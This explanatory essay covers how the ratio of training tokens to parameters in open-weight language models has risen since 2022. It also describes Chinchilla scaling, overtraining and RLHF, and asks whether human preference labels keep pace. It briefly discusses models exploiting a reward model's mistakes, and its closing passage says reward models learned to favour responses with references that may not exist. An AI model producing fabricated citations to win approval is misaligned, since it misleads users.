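# Training data per parameter in language models since 2022, and whether human feedback can keep up

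## How language models are trained on text and on human judgements

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every piece of text that might come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers train the model in two stages. In pretraining, which comes first and takes longest, the model learns to predict text using a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code that software gathers and cleans. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, for instance whether it answers a question or merely continues in the same style. For this stage, developers have relied heavily on people to read the model's responses and judge which are better.

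In open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, training tokens per active parameter rose about thirty-fold between 2022 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI models. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and active parameters are the ones it uses to process each token. People still read and judge text at the same speed as before.

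### Tokens, parameters and pretraining

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English text, or three quarters of a word. A trillion tokens is therefore roughly 750 billion words.

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside the model. Large models have billions of them, all set randomly at the start. During pretraining, the model reads real text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training software then checks which token came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Training aims to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. Nobody has to label the text, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in the textbook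 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), because the correct answer is the token that comes next. People still choose the sources and write the filters, but that work does not grow with every extra page.

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of its network into many blocks and uses a small routing component to send each token to only a few of them. The parameters that process a given token are called active parameters. Epoch AI lists Meta's Llama 4 Scout as having 109 billion parameters in total, of which 17 billion are active. Its ratio of training tokens to parameters is more than six times higher if only active parameters are counted, so a tokens-per-parameter figure is hard to interpret without knowing which count it uses.

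### Why a fixed budget gives a best ratio

Training cost depends on both model size and text. Each parameter of a dense model takes part in about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and D training tokens needs a budget of

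C ≈ 6ND operations.

With C fixed, a developer who doubles the model must halve the text.

Before 2022, most developers favoured larger models over more training text. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Models grew accordingly, with GPT-3 reaching 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion, while their training text stayed at around 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they trained models of different sizes with the same amount of compute and plotted the final loss. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity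 and larger ones had seen too little text when the compute ran out.

They also fitted a formula to the results, usually known by the name of the model they went on to train, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the loss that no model can remove, since text is not fully predictable even to an ideal reader. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, and it shrinks as the amount of text grows. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the curve to real training runs.

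Finding the best split takes one line of calculus. Put D = C/(6N) into the formula, so that N is the only free quantity, and set the derivative to zero. The result is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

which means that, at the best split, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more text. Away from that point the developer can do better by moving budget from one to the other. Solving for the two quantities shows that the best N grows as C to the power β/(α+β), and the best D as C to the power α/(α+β). If α and β are about equal, both grow as the square root of the budget and their ratio hardly moves.

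The ratio's actual value depends on the constants, and here the original paper had a fault. Its two other methods pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, but its fitted formula implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off a published chart, refitted the curve and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and these do give about 20. (B is very uncertain, with a standard error of more than half its value.)

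With the corrected constants, the best use of Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations is a model of about 72 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. Limited size and limited text then each add about 0.08 to the loss. Gopher itself was trained on about one token per parameter. At that ratio, by the formula, limited size adds 0.05 and limited text adds 0.13, a higher total for nearly the same compute.

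Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against Gopher's 60.0. These were their only two comparable runs at that scale, but later work has mostly supported the ratio of tokens to parameters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 per cent. They redid the fit under three interpretations of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

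It is less settled whether 20 holds for other data and much larger budgets. In *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), both exponents equal one third, which makes the best ratio the same at every budget. *Skaling* (2026) draws on the same collection of training runs, called Farseer, but reports a ratio that falls as budgets grow. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times beyond the data, it estimates a best ratio of 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while a Chinchilla-style formula gives about 380. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite a finding that better text lowers the best ratio. Twenty is a sound rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, in conditions close to those of the original experiments. A developer who also cares about the cost of running the model afterwards may have good reason to go far above 20, which is called overtraining.

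When the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant, the amount of training text grows in proportion to the size of the model. By the first of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on about 20 billion tokens, and a model with 1 trillion parameters on about 21 trillion.

### From predicting text to following instructions

A pretrained model is very good at continuing text, but few users want that. OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. It responded with three more requests for stories. This is a reasonable continuation of web text, since writing prompts often come in lists.

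The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first developed for simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the work after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers.

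Contractors first wrote example responses to 12,725 training prompts, most of which they had also written themselves. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses, using the same next-token method as in pretraining. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model roughly how to respond, but writing good answers by hand is slow, and the model can only imitate what someone has written.

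Comparing answers is easier than writing them, so for another 33,207 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers, the labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses from best to worst. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the dataset held at least 199,000 preference labels, each a judgement of which of two responses is better. Labels from the same prompt are far from independent, though. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the model they were training overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they had to keep the pairs from each prompt together.

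That model was the reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and produces a single number, the score. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. For two responses Y and Y′ to the same prompt, with scores r(Y) and r(Y′), Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, write it as

P(Y preferred to Y′) = exp(r(Y)) / (exp(r(Y)) + exp(r(Y′)))

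The probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of three points gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Each pair adds −log P(preferred response wins) to the loss. This term is large when the reward model scores the preferred response far below the other one, and close to zero when it scores it far above.

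In the last step, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model wrote responses to a further 31,144 prompts. The reward model scored them, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces human labellers in this step, so a limited number of human judgements can guide training on responses that no labeller reads.

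The substitution has an obvious weakness: a reward model is only an approximation, and a language model that chases its scores hard enough will find its mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model drifted from its fine-tuned starting point:

reward = r(x, y) − β log(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, p is the probability that the current model gives to that response, and p₀ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to it. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in the Chinchilla formula. Training also included some ordinary pretraining updates, because without them the model got worse at several standard language tests.

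### What InstructGPT showed in 2022

Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made up information in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

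Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group who had produced none of the training data, and this group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as the 40 training labellers. This suggests that the model had not simply learned those labellers' tastes. The labels were noisy, as two training labellers agreed on which response was better only about 73 per cent of the time, and most comparisons had just one labeller to save money. The labellers were also not representative of people in general, since they were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia and worked from instructions that OpenAI had written.

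Some of the training carried over to tasks that labellers had barely covered. About 96 per cent of the data was in English, yet InstructGPT wrote a French story about a frog, and it answered questions about computer code more reliably than GPT-3 did. This was seen in only a few hand-picked prompts and was not measured, and the model still made obvious mistakes, such as accepting a false assumption in a question.

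Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the largest model together took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

Training methods have changed a good deal since InstructGPT, and Van Duijn and colleagues list the main additions. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. With AI feedback, a model makes the judgements instead of a person. Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a program compiles or a mathematical answer is correct. Human preference labels are still one way developers teach a model what people want, and they come from a different source than pretraining text.

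GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and turning it into InstructGPT took human work on about 46,000 training prompts. No formula connected those two numbers. The Chinchilla formula relates text to parameters and has no term for human labels, so developers can't use it to work out how many labels to collect. Software can fetch another trillion tokens, but people have to read the model's outputs to make another hundred thousand careful comparisons. If developers train each parameter on thirty times as much text, do they also need more human judgements to shape the model's output, and if so, how many more?

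## How far training data per parameter has risen, and why

Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman published the thirty-fold figure on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in August 2025. They estimated that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, which compounds to about 30 over three years. They also found that recent models had about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio recommends, or roughly 400 tokens per active parameter. Dividing 400 by 30 gives about 13 tokens per active parameter in 2022, a little below what Hoffmann and colleagues recommended that year.

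Training data per parameter has risen since 2022 because developers have used more text and fewer parameters. BLOOM, an open model from July 2022, had 176 billion parameters and was trained on 379 billion tokens. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and uses 32 billion parameters for each token. The text grew 41 times and the active parameters shrank to less than a fifth, so tokens per active parameter rose 225-fold, from 2.15 to 484. These two models are an extreme pair. The average rise across many models is much smaller, and its size depends on which models are included.

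### A thin sample in 2022

Epoch AI's table of individual models lists four open-weight models released between May and August 2022, and their ratios of training data to parameters vary widely. BLOOM had 2 tokens per active parameter, GLM-130B had 3, UL2 had 50 and NLLB had 97. NLLB is a translation system, and its figure is based on a count of words rather than tokens, which Epoch AI estimated by multiplying 18 billion sentence pairs by 20 words each. Chinchilla, which had a ratio of 20, does not belong in the sample because DeepMind never released its weights.

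The geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, is here the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together. It is 13.4, close to the starting point that Somala and Edelman's figures imply. The table also has two models from July 2025, Kimi K2 at 484 and LG's EXAONE 4.0 at 438. Their geometric mean is 460, a 34-fold rise, which agrees well with the published trend. But without UL2 and NLLB, the starting point drops to 2.6 and the rise becomes almost 180-fold, while without BLOOM and GLM-130B, the starting point is 70 and the rise is less than seven-fold. A trend line through every year's models is more reliable than a comparison of end points, though with so few early models, one or two can still change its slope.

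Some of the entries are also estimates. The website *synthetic pretraining tracker*, which collects the token counts that developers have published, lists those for Grok-1 and Mistral Large 2 as undisclosed. Epoch AI gives 6.2 trillion tokens for Grok-1, with its confidence marked as speculative, and 29 trillion for Mistral Large 2. The Mistral figure matches the result of the formula C = 6ND for a 123-billion-parameter model and Epoch AI's compute estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so it was probably calculated from that estimate.

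Better evidence of the rise comes from developers who released new versions of a model at nearly the same size. Meta's largest first-generation Llama had 65 billion parameters and 22 training tokens per parameter. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had 29, and Llama 3 at the same size, released in April 2024, had 214. The ratio rose almost ten-fold in 14 months. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen models went from 42 to 96 to 248 tokens per parameter in about ten months. Both series rose faster than 3.1 times a year, and almost all of the increase came from more training text. The ratio has therefore clearly risen, but thirty-fold is only a rough estimate of how much.

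The trend covers only open-weight models, because the leading closed laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish training-token or parameter counts for their main models. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated parameter counts from prices and speeds. In late 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens, against at most 55 tokens a second and $30 for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil inferred that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4, and warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Prices help estimate size because larger models cost more to run, but they can't be used to infer much about how much text went into training. Open developers sometimes omit training-token counts too. Moonshot's 2026 model card for *Kimi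 K3* lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters but no count of training tokens.

### Active and total parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice between counting active and total parameters can change the ratio more than three years of progress did. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, describes two such models. The larger one, V4-Pro, was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is 673 tokens per active parameter, about 34 times the Chinchilla ratio, but 21 tokens per total parameter, almost exactly the Chinchilla ratio. The table below combines DeepSeek-AI's numbers with those of Epoch AI and the *synthetic pretraining tracker*.

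| Model | Training tokens | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 0.38 trillion | 176 billion | 176 billion | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | 37 billion | 671 billion | 400 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 40 trillion | 17 billion | 109 billion | 2,353 | 367 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 484 | 15.5 |
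| GLM-5 (2026) | 28.5 trillion | 40 billion | 744 billion | 713 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 673 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 32 trillion | 13 billion | 284 billion | 2,462 | 113 |

The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic the model does per token, and so most of the cost of training and running it. The total number determines how much memory the model takes up, and is probably a better guide to how much it can learn. Hoffmann and colleagues derived their ratio from dense models, where the two counts are equal, so it is unclear which count to use when comparing a sparse model's ratio with 20.

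One controlled comparison suggests that counting only active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, is misleading. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, compares a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion, trained on the same data with the same settings. The mixture-of-experts model uses fewer than 5 billion parameters per token, about a seventh as many as the dense model, but scored only 1.2 to 3.7 points lower on four standard tests. It was trained on about 4,700 tokens per active parameter, compared with 680 for the dense model. Counting all its parameters lowers its ratio to about 610, which is more consistent with the two models' similar scores. (These ratios, like the paper's, exclude the parameters that convert tokens to and from numbers.) The comparison covers only one pair of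 models, and the mixture-of-experts model also had a new design for another component.

The choice of denominator also affects the thirty-fold trend. Open developers have moved from dense models towards mixture-of-experts models, which raises tokens per active parameter even if the amount of training text stays the same. With total parameters as the denominator, the geometric mean in Epoch AI's table rises from 7 tokens per parameter for the four 2022 models to 82 for the two from July 2025, which is a 12-fold rise rather than a 34-fold one. The switch to mixture-of-experts models therefore accounts for a factor of about three, and the remaining factor of 12 comes from more text per total parameter.

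### One body of text, many ratios

The ratio also varies widely among models that learned from exactly the same text. The *K2-Horizon* team trained four of its six models on one collection of 22 trillion tokens. The ratios are:

| K2-Horizon model | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|
| 3.7 billion, dense | about 5,800 |
| 7 billion, dense | about 3,200 |
| 32 billion, dense | about 680 |
| 36 billion, mixture-of-experts | about 4,700 |

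Alibaba did the same on a larger scale with Qwen3, training every size on 36 trillion tokens, according to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*. That is 60,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 1,125 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Developers do this because, once they have collected and filtered a large body of text, training a small model on it takes little compute compared with the flagship run, and the small model keeps improving.

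A survey that includes many small models will therefore find much higher ratios than one restricted to flagships. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) checked 257 base models whose developers state both parameter count and training tokens. Among dense models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, it was 1,640 per active parameter. The collection includes older releases such as Llama 2 and Falcon, so the medians for current models alone would probably be higher. Compared with these medians, the 400 tokens per parameter that Somala and Edelman's trend implies is high for a dense model of 70 billion parameters and low for one of 3 billion.

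This is a reason to be cautious about applying the ratio to human feedback. The smallest Qwen3 model has 53 times as many tokens per parameter as the 32-billion-parameter one, and it was trained on the same text. It would be odd to conclude that it needs 53 times as many preference labels. If the amount of pretraining does affect how many labels a model needs, total tokens are at least as plausible a cause as tokens per parameter, and the two can change by very different amounts. From BLOOM to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, total tokens rose 87-fold, tokens per active parameter about 310-fold and tokens per total parameter about ten-fold.

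### Why developers go past the best ratio

Models today do not need more text per parameter than models did in 2022. In the refits by Schaeffer and colleagues, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget is still about 20 tokens per parameter. It fell by 0.6 to 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute, depending on how they counted parameters, but that drift is too small to be sure of. They could make the best ratio rise with compute only by deliberately distorting the parameter counts, for example by adding the same number to every model's count. *Skaling* puts the optimum at 20 to 40 for very large budgets, which is also far below 400. Developers use far more text than this because they are minimising a different cost.

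The Chinchilla calculation counts only the compute used for training. Running a model with N parameters also takes about 2N operations per generated token, which adds up when millions of people use it. Within limits, a smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one if the developer trains it on enough extra text. The longer training happens once, and the smaller model then uses less compute for every token it generates.

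A common illustration compares Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with a 13-billion-parameter model, using the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28). For Chinchilla, limited size adds 0.083 to the loss and limited text adds 0.163, a total of 0.247. For the smaller model, limited size alone adds 0.148. To match Chinchilla, it has to bring the text term down to 0.099, and solving B/D^β = 0.099 gives D ≈ 8.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens (N × D), so on these numbers overtraining the smaller model takes 12 per cent more training compute than Chinchilla, but generating each token takes less than a fifth as much.

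Besiroglu and colleagues showed that these constants fit the data poorly. With their corrected values, Chinchilla's size term is 0.081 and its text term is 0.075, a total of 0.156. The 13-billion-parameter model's size term is 0.146, so matching that total requires a text term of 0.010, which takes more than 300 trillion tokens. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes.

| Parameters | Running cost | Tokens needed, original constants | Training compute | Tokens needed, corrected constants | Training compute |
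|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 100% | 1.4 trillion | 100% | 1.4 trillion | 100% |
| 35 billion | 50% | 2.4 trillion | 84% | 3.7 trillion | 130% |
| 20 billion | 29% | 4.3 trillion | 89% | 16 trillion | 330% |
| 13 billion | 19% | 8.4 trillion | 112% | over 300 trillion | over 4,000% |

The original constants make overtraining appear to take little extra compute because they put the best ratio near 70 tokens per parameter. By that standard, Chinchilla was too large for its budget, and a model half its size could match its performance with less compute for both training and running. By the corrected constants, Chinchilla was about the right size, and matching it with a smaller model takes more training compute. A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match it with any amount of text.

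Under the corrected constants, moderate overtraining still reduces total compute if enough people use the model. The 35-billion-parameter version needs about 1.8 × 10²³ more operations to train but saves 7 × 10¹⁰ on each generated token, so the savings match the extra training compute after 2.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI (2025) reported that ChatGPT was handling over 3 billion messages a day by August 2025. If a typical reply has 300 tokens, that is about 0.9 trillion tokens a day, and a service of that size would reach 2.6 trillion in three days. The 20-billion-parameter version, which has a ratio of about 800, would take about two weeks to make up its extra training compute. Including the compute used to read prompts would shorten both times. These estimates extrapolate far beyond Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, which stopped at 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

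Small models have improved more than this curve suggests, because developers have also changed other things. In December 2024 Erdil noted that Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, beat the original GPT-4 on a composite of benchmarks. He attributed the shrinking of frontier models mainly to a jump in demand after ChatGPT, which made running costs a large part of a model's total cost. Another cause was distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Developers had also switched from the Kaplan advice to the Chinchilla advice, although that change could only happen once. Finally, they had begun building models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The cost per token matters much more if a model generates ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees.

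When a developer gives a model away, its users pay to run it and need hardware with enough memory to hold it. The 0.9-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* was designed for phones, and the next two sizes for home computers. Memory on these devices fixes the number of parameters in advance, so training on more text is one of the few ways left to improve the model.

### Repeated sampling

Long reasoning is one way of spending more computation on an answer. Another is to ask the model the same question many times, which makes small models look better still. Suppose a model gets a given problem right with probability p. The probability that at least one of k independent attempts is right, known as pass@k, is

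pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 27 attempts succeeds is 75 per cent. A smaller model is less likely to succeed on each attempt, but it can make more attempts for the same money.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out which of these effects wins. They fixed two budgets, one for training (6ND) and one for answering (2Nk), and looked for the best combination of parameters, training tokens and attempts. In one version they added a term for attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

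L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

With the answering budget fixed, k equals that budget divided by 2N, so a smaller N gives a larger k and a smaller last term. The other version predicts pass@k directly and accounts for some questions being harder than others. The researchers fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 they trained themselves to cover the overtrained range. Under both versions, the optimal model is much smaller and trained on far more tokens per parameter than under the Chinchilla formula.

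The researchers also compared real models with the same two budgets. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best model near the Chinchilla ratio had 455 million parameters. The budgets allowed it two attempts, and it scored 27.3 per cent. A model with 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter was allowed 27 attempts and scored 49.9 per cent. The overtrained model won on all eight tasks. It kept its lead after fine-tuning on the three tasks where this was tried, although the best ratio fell somewhat because overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

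The result is a limited guide to large models because every model in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters. Some of the wins were also tiny, such as 0.14 per cent against 0.07 on a set of school science questions. Pass@k gives full credit if a single attempt is right, which helps a user only if there is a way to pick out the right one. A test suite makes this easy for a computer program, but someone has to read all 27 versions of an essay or a piece of advice. The argument for extreme overtraining is therefore strongest for tasks that can be checked automatically.

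### Whether the rise can continue

If the ratio keeps growing 3.1 times a year, in three more years it will rise from 400 to about 12,000 tokens per active parameter. A model with 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would then need about 580 trillion tokens. DCLM-RefinedWeb, a lightly filtered copy of the public web that researchers often use, holds 24 trillion, many of them near-duplicates, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has already used more than that. So for large models, the ratio can't keep rising at the same rate on human text alone.

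The rise may already have slowed. DeepSeek-AI's flagship went from 400 tokens per active parameter in December 2024 to 673 in 2026, whereas a single year at the old rate would have taken it past 1,200. Zhipu trained GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, on 23 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, a ratio of 719, and its successor GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion with 40 billion, a ratio of 713. Both developers used more text, but they also enlarged their models. Moonshot has more than tripled the active parameters of its flagship, from 32 billion in Kimi K2 to 104 billion in *Kimi K3*, and would need 50 trillion tokens to keep K2's ratio. In 2024, Erdil expected something like this, arguing that better hardware makes larger models affordable to run and that very small ones have limited capabilities. Three companies are a small sample, though, and small models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash still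 have very high ratios.

One way developers can stretch the supply of training text is to discard less of it. They usually rank web pages by quality and train on the best few per cent. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a team largely from Apple trained over 500 models on differently filtered text. At a budget of 10²⁰ operations, models did best on the top 3 per cent of the data. The team estimates that the best share rises to 30 per cent at 10²³ operations. Out of 24 trillion tokens, those shares are about 0.7 trillion and 7 trillion. Larger runs can therefore use text that would make a smaller model worse. However, the main experiments used compute-optimal ratios of tokens to parameters, so they do not show how much filtering suits a small model that a developer plans to overtrain.

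Another way is to use the same text more than once. In the formula that Huang and colleagues fitted, the k-th pass over a body of text is worth

e^(−(k−1)/R*)

of a first pass, where R* measures how slowly repetition loses its value. For a model with 100 different tokens per parameter, R* is 14.6. The fourth pass is then worth 81 per cent of a fresh one and the tenth 54 per cent, and even endless repetition adds up to no more than about 16 times the original text. R* rises with the amount of different text per parameter, so overtrained models should tolerate repetition better than most. Four passes did no harm in any of their experiments. Those experiments went no further than four passes and 778 million parameters, so the figures for later passes are extrapolations. Repetition also adds to the token count without adding any text. A model with 1,040 tokens per parameter, the median for dense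 models of 1 to 10 billion, might have seen only 260 different ones if its developer went over the data four times.

Huang and colleagues were mainly testing a design change that feeds the model's final internal state for each token into its processing of the next. Models with this change reached the same loss with up to 47 per cent less text. If large models show similar savings, a developer could use them to improve performance or to train on less text per parameter.

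The largest new source of tokens is text that models write. Meta used none from other language models to pretrain Llama 3.1 in 2024. The *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens out of 10 trillion for Microsoft's Phi-4, and 8 trillion out of 17 trillion for Arcee's Trinity Large. *K2-Horizon* reports generating about 10 trillion. Much of this text is human writing that a model has rephrased. Nvidia, for instance, used a Qwen model to rephrase web pages into 2.1 trillion tokens for Nemotron 3 Nano. The French company Pleias trained two very small models on 200 billion tokens generated from only 50,000 Wikipedia articles. The supply of synthetic text depends on computing power, so it has no fixed limit. But synthetic tokens cost more than scraped ones, and paraphrasing a page ten times adds little new information.

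Epoch AI forecasts that developers will probably be able to keep scaling up training until 2030, though they may need synthetic text and data such as images and video to ease the data shortage. Moonshot, for example, made Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, which doubled its ratio to about 950 tokens per active parameter. Total training tokens will therefore probably keep rising, while people write a shrinking share of them. Tokens per active parameter could rise much further in small models, but another thirty-fold increase in three years looks very unlikely in the largest ones.

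## The view that human feedback is falling behind

On this view, human judgement shapes a shrinking share of what models learn, because people can't supply it as fast as developers add training text. Alignment may then become less reliable as training runs grow. The argument rests on how many labels developers collect, what good ones cost and how little information each carries.

### Label counts beside token counts

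InstructGPT's labellers made at least 199,000 comparisons for a model trained on 300 billion tokens. Anthropic built a dataset of similar size in the same year. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports about 118,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses, and another 44,000 in which they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

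Meta soon collected far more. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons for a family of models pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. Meta's model card for Llama 3 lists over 15 trillion tokens and over 10 million human-annotated examples, though some of the examples may be responses that people wrote rather than comparisons.

Public datasets are much smaller. *HelpSteer2* (2024), from the chipmaker Nvidia, covers 10,681 prompts with two rated responses each. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has 40,476 comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, but people verified fewer than 500,000 of them and models handled the rest. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where members of the public compare two unnamed models. The site had gathered 250,000 votes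 by February 2026.

| Model or dataset | Human labels | Training tokens | Tokens per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | at least 199,000 | 0.3 trillion | up to 1.5 million |
| Anthropic's dataset (2022) | 162,000 | – | – |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1.42 million | 2 trillion | 1.4 million |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | over 10 million examples | over 15 trillion | about 1.5 million |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 10,681 | – | – |
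| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 | – | – |
| Skywork's dataset (2025) | under 500,000 | – | – |
| compar:IA (2026) | 250,000 | – | – |

(Dashes mark datasets published without a token count.)

The three models with both figures do not show human feedback falling behind. Training text grew 50-fold from GPT-3 to Llama 3, and the number of labels seems to have grown about as fast. The match may be partly luck, because both label counts are uncertain. InstructGPT's 199,000 comparisons is a minimum. If its labellers had ranked nine responses to every prompt, the true figure would be 1.2 million, or one for every 250,000 tokens. The Llama 3 count may also mix several kinds of annotation. The gap is much clearer for developers who rely on public data. Someone who pretrained a model on 15 trillion tokens and aligned it with HelpSteer3-Preference alone would have one comparison for every 370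 million tokens.

Suppose that Llama 2's rate is the right one. Dividing 2 trillion tokens by 1,418,091 comparisons gives 1.41 million tokens per comparison. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, which at the same rate would need

33 × 10¹² / 1.41 × 10⁶ ≈ 23.4 million comparisons.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human preference sample costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. At that price, 23.4 million comparisons would cost $30 million to $36 million. Liu and colleagues put their own labels at $0.10 to $0.70 each, which would make the total $2 million to $16 million. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Even the highest of these totals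 is about 0.1% of that budget, so if human feedback is falling behind at the largest companies, the price of ordinary labels is not the reason.

### Why useful labels cost more

Ordinary labels may not be good enough. Bai and colleagues recruited most of their workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and about 20 of these supplied some 80 per cent of that group's data. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. A reward model trained on such choices learns to favour responses with references, whether or not the references exist.

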